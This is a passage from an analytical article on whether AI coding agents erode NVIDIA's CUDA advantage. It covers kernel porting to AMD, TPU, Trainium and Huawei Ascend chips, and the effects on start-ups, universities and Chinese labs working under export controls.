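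The shortage of skilled people also favours NVIDIA. Han writes that very few good kernel engineers exist and that many of them work at NVIDIA. Patel and colleagues found that AMD paid its AI software engineers considerably less. Some who turned AMD down said the work felt like porting features that NVIDIA had developed two years earlier. Agents can now do more of this porting, which might make the remaining jobs more attractive. Agents also let one engineer supervise several ports at once, but the engineer still has to recognise a wrong result.

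NVIDIA's CUDA licence forbids users to decompile or disassemble the compiled output of its tools in order to translate it for other companies' chips. HIPIFY, SCALE and most agents avoid this restriction because they start from source code, which a lab is free to port if it wrote the code or has a suitable licence. If a lab depends on a package that comes only in compiled form, the licence forbids translating it this way, even if an agent could. The lab would have to ask for the source or write a replacement from the published method.

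Researchers who invent a new method usually release a CUDA version first. For example, Patel and colleagues report that AMD's software took several quarters to get an optimised version of FlashAttention. Mamba's inventors released only CUDA code, so AMD's engineers had to port it. Each new user also makes CUDA more useful to others, partly because its four million outside developers find bugs quickly, while some bugs in AMD's software went unnoticed for months.

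Agents could weaken this habit or strengthen it. Suppose two useful methods come out each month for CUDA only, and each takes six months to reach AMD. At any time, AMD users lack 2 × 6 = 12 methods. If agents help researchers release four methods a month but also cut the delay to a week, AMD users lack only about one. The gap shrinks this much only if someone ports and tests every method, including those that few people use.

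### Whether the barrier has gone or moved

Some people in the industry think CUDA's advantage is disappearing. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it*, Jeremy Nixon of Infinity presents his company's 10-hour rebuild of CUDA-like software as proof that rivals are overcoming that advantage. Marshall Choy of Rebellions, a Korean chip start-up, says CUDA "is no longer a factor" for running finished models. He argues that companies running models care more about cost than peak speed, so they want software that works on many chips.

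Both men have products to sell, but Choy's argument is reasonable for inference. It is weaker for research, where models change often and the code must compute gradients as well as outputs.

Shan and colleagues take a middle position. They think agents have made writing and testing software a much smaller advantage than it was a year ago, but NVIDIA's lead has moved to systems of many chips. They point out that recent models may have up to 512 experts and use only 4 to 10 per token. Splitting DeepSeek-R1's 256 experts across eight GPUs puts 32 on each, while splitting them across 64 GPUs puts only four on each and leaves more memory for customers' requests. But the GPUs then have to send tokens to each other constantly, so the speed depends on the network and the scheduling as well as on the kernels.

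Meta's experience supports this view. Its engineers had to redesign parts of AMD's communication library, and they reported little help from agents outside the kernels. But how much this limits research depends on the experiment's size. A student with eight GPUs in one machine doesn't need to spread a model's experts over 64 GPUs. The harder work outside the kernels is mainly a barrier for organisations that can afford large clusters, and they can usually afford engineers too.

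Checking ported code is a bigger burden for small groups. An agent can write their tests in an afternoon, but the training runs still take up their few chips. Xu Bing of INT21 expects verification to become CUDA's next advantage. He argues that CUDA has the richest set of verification tools and that agents work more efficiently with them, 凤凰网 reports. This is plausible, since agents in the Trainium tests relied heavily on clear error messages. Chris Lattner of Modular says agents also have far fewer public examples of chip software to learn from than of ordinary applications.

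NVIDIA replies that agents help it too. Ankit Patel, who runs its developer programmes, told Business Insider that the company uses coding agents to develop CUDA faster and test it more widely. Buck says that AI coding is "accelerating CUDA adoption". He describes NVIDIA researchers who use Claude with Warp, the company's Python framework for simulation, and says they have become much more productive because the agents can use CUDA's libraries.

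The evidence on kernels partly supports NVIDIA's argument, since language models need less help with CUDA than with HIP, Pallas or NKI. Xu thinks the outcome depends on whether competitors catch up faster than NVIDIA moves into new areas. That is the right test for the chip market, but not for access to research. If agents halve the cost of working on both NVIDIA and AMD chips, NVIDIA keeps its lead, but more people can afford to do research on either.

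### Large labs

Large labs could pay to port their code before AI agents became good at it. CUDA has not prevented Google, Meta or Anthropic from using other hardware on a large scale.

Agents mainly let these labs start using a new chip sooner, as Anthropic did with the MI355X. Their research is now limited by chips, electricity and the money to pay for both.

### Start-ups

Start-ups can rent AMD GPUs, TPUs or Trainium by the hour, but moving their code has often cost too much to make this worthwhile. According to the Business Insider report that 凤凰网 summarises, internal Amazon documents described CUDA as a major obstacle to getting customers to use Trainium.

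Agents can change that calculation even for a small company. In the previous section's example, a port cost $300,000 and saved $0.60 per chip-hour, so a company with 50 chips needed almost 14 months to recover the cost. If agents cut the cost to $60,000, the company needs

$$\frac{60{,}000}{0.60 \times 50} = 2{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

or less than three months. A start-up that changes its model several times a year might therefore consider a port that it would previously have rejected.

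The start-up still needs someone who can judge the results. Modular's quick port relied on specialists, but a ten-person company making a medical model, for example, may have no kernel engineer. It can avoid most of the risk by using standard PyTorch operations and existing kernels, and then CUDA hardly limits it. If its main idea requires an unusual kernel, it needs to hire an expert or stay with NVIDIA. For most start-ups, though, the budget for chips is probably a tighter limit than the software.

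### Universities

Many university groups can get non-NVIDIA chips for free, so they have the most to gain if porting code takes little work. Google's TPU Research Cloud regularly lends researchers 8 to 16 chips at a time. Patel and colleagues say it also provides more than 1,000 chips at a time for one or two weeks. In 2020, a high-school student used free TPUs to train a model that could compete with GPT-2. Volunteers later also used free TPUs to train GPT-J, a well-known open model, and published code from which others learned to use JAX on TPUs.

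Two weeks on 1,000 chips is as much chip time as almost five years on eight. But debugging time counts against the allocation, so a group that loses three of the 14 days to problems with the port loses about a fifth of its chip time. The group should therefore have an agent port the code and test it on a small slice before the large allocation starts.

AWS started a similar programme, Build on Trainium, in 2024. It offers university researchers free computing time and access to a research cluster of up to 40,000 Trainium chips, as part of a $110 million investment. Most researchers know NKI less well than CUDA, so an agent that can write NKI code removes an obstacle to using Trainium.

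Public supercomputers provide a third option. LUMI in Finland has nearly 12,000 of AMD's MI250X GPUs, and Frontier in the United States has more than 37,000. Researchers apply for time with a proposal and usually don't pay for it. In 2024, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, showed that this hardware can support serious language-model research. They trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model once on LUMI and once on NVIDIA A100s, and the two versions scored almost the same. They did this before today's agents existed, but the institute has professional engineers, which most university groups lack.

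The results on agents don't transfer directly to these machines. AMD ran its tests on the MI300X and newer chips, while the MI250X belongs to the older generation that can turn very small 16-bit numbers into zero. Supercomputers also run jobs in a queue, and an agent that waits an hour to test each version of a kernel would need a month for 720 trials. Reserving one machine for a day and letting the agent run all its tests inside a single job is better.

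NVIDIA also competes for university researchers. Patel and colleagues report that it has donated B200 systems to labs at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of California, San Diego, along with free cloud access. A lab with such a machine has little reason to port its code to other chips, and its next paper will probably come with CUDA code. The donations help researchers, but they also reinforce the reliance on CUDA that makes other chips harder to use.

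Most university groups have too few chips from any maker. For those with access to TPUs, Trainium or an AMD supercomputer, the main limit used to be writing the port and is now finding someone with the time and knowledge to check it. A doctoral student can learn to do the checking, but this takes months away from the student's own research.

### Chinese labs, Huawei chips and TileLang

US export controls restrict Chinese labs' access to NVIDIA's best chips, so for them a port can decide whether an experiment happens at all. The main domestic alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. The research group Epoch AI estimates how the two companies compare in 2026:

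| | Huawei | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total compute, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Leading chip and its peak 4-bit rate | Ascend 950, 2 petaFLOPS | B300, 13.5 petaFLOPS |

Huawei's output is just under 4% of NVIDIA's. Better software can't close this gap. Even if agents doubled the useful work done by every Ascend chip, the total would still be less than 8% of NVIDIA's. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main bottleneck. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028.

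The chips that Huawei does make rely on CANN, its counterpart to CUDA. CANN is far less mature according to Epoch AI, so the real gap with NVIDIA's chips is probably larger than the specifications suggest. DeepSeek and Huawei are trying to improve the software. On 30 September 2026, they released open-source libraries for computation and communication and described a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips, Reuters reported in *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). Uko (2026) notes in *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* that the tools build on CANN rather than replacing Huawei's lower software layers.

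The release also supports TileLang, a language for writing kernels. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) designed it for kernels that merge several operations. They say in *TileLang* that such kernels are hard to optimise in Triton because the programmer has too little control. TileLang lets the programmer specify where each tile of data sits in memory, when it moves and how the chip divides up the work. 凤凰网 reports that the language already supports NVIDIA, AMD and Apple chips, with a separate version for Ascend. DeepSeek has also published TileLang kernels for operations such as choosing experts.

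SemiAnalysis credits TileLang to a community organisation, though some reports call it DeepSeek's own language. The difference affects lock-in because chip makers are more likely to support a language that no competitor or customer controls.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in 2026 that coding agents and TileLang had made AI software easier to develop. His remarks come from leaked minutes that neither he nor the company has confirmed. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that, according to the minutes, TileLang reduces performance by only 1–2%. Also according to the minutes, most remaining problems with Huawei's software should be solved within a year, and production capacity is the main constraint.

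Liang's optimism about the hardware is harder to assess. The minutes describe Huawei's large 950 system as comparable with NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Liang's comparison could therefore be right for generating text, which depends on memory bandwidth, but wrong for pretraining.

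Training on Huawei chips is the least certain part. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes Liang as cautiously optimistic but short on specifics, and says that investors asked more questions about this than about anything else. Huawei does not expect its systems to be widely used for training until 2027. It has reportedly allocated 16,000 Ascend 950s to DeepSeek. At about half an H100 each, they would equal about 8,000 H100s on paper. That would be a useful addition for DeepSeek, which reportedly has the equivalent of 20,000 NVIDIA H-series GPUs.

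In the minutes, Liang attributes all of China's disadvantages in AI to a lack of computing power. However, in a translated transcript of the same meeting, published by Momentum Works, he says exploratory research needs very few chips and depends on ideas. He expects shortages of skilled people to ease within two or three years. But half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labelling data, and he says more money wouldn't speed up the labelling much.

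These remarks are compatible if they refer to different stages. A researcher can try an idea on a small model with a few chips, but training a model the size of the largest American ones takes far more chips than DeepSeek has. At that scale, access to chips now limits Chinese labs more than CUDA does. Software remains a serious obstacle for smaller Chinese groups that have Ascend chips but lack engineers like DeepSeek's and direct help from Huawei.

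### Who gets the porting agents

A company that develops leading models can use a new one on its own code before outsiders can. If the strongest models are restricted or expensive, the labs that already have the most chips will also port their code first. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, so Chinese groups must rely mainly on other models.

The size of this advantage depends on the task. In the Trainium tests, a leading model was far better than a small open-weight one at writing kernels from scratch, but open-weight models did almost as well as Claude Sonnet 4 at speeding up kernels that already worked. At the costs measured for AccelOpt, tuning 20 kernels costs about $320 with open-weight models and roughly $8,300 with Claude Sonnet 4. A group with little money could pay for a leading model to write the first correct version of a kernel, then use an open-weight model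 for the long search for a faster one.

Much of the surrounding software is free. Autocomp, Hyperloom and TileLang are open source, and DeepSeek has released its models since R1 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Knowledge of how to build such agents is also spreading. At NeurIPS, a major AI conference, a team that included people from AMD, NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and several universities gave a public tutorial, *How to Build Agents to Generate Kernels for Faster LLMs* (Rafati, Li and colleagues, 2025).

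Small groups are therefore more likely to run short of test chips and expert reviewers than of agents, and a university group can't solve a hardware shortage alone. SiliconANGLE's *AMD calls its shot, but the real race is engineering velocity* (2026) argues that a shortage of test machines now limits even AMD more than a lack of engineers does.

Research groups can share this work, however. If 20 groups need the same attention kernel for LUMI, one of them can port it and publish the code with its tests, gradient checks and training curves. The others then only have to confirm that the kernel works with their own tensor shapes and software versions. Most researchers who use NVIDIA chips already depend on kernels that someone else wrote and tested.
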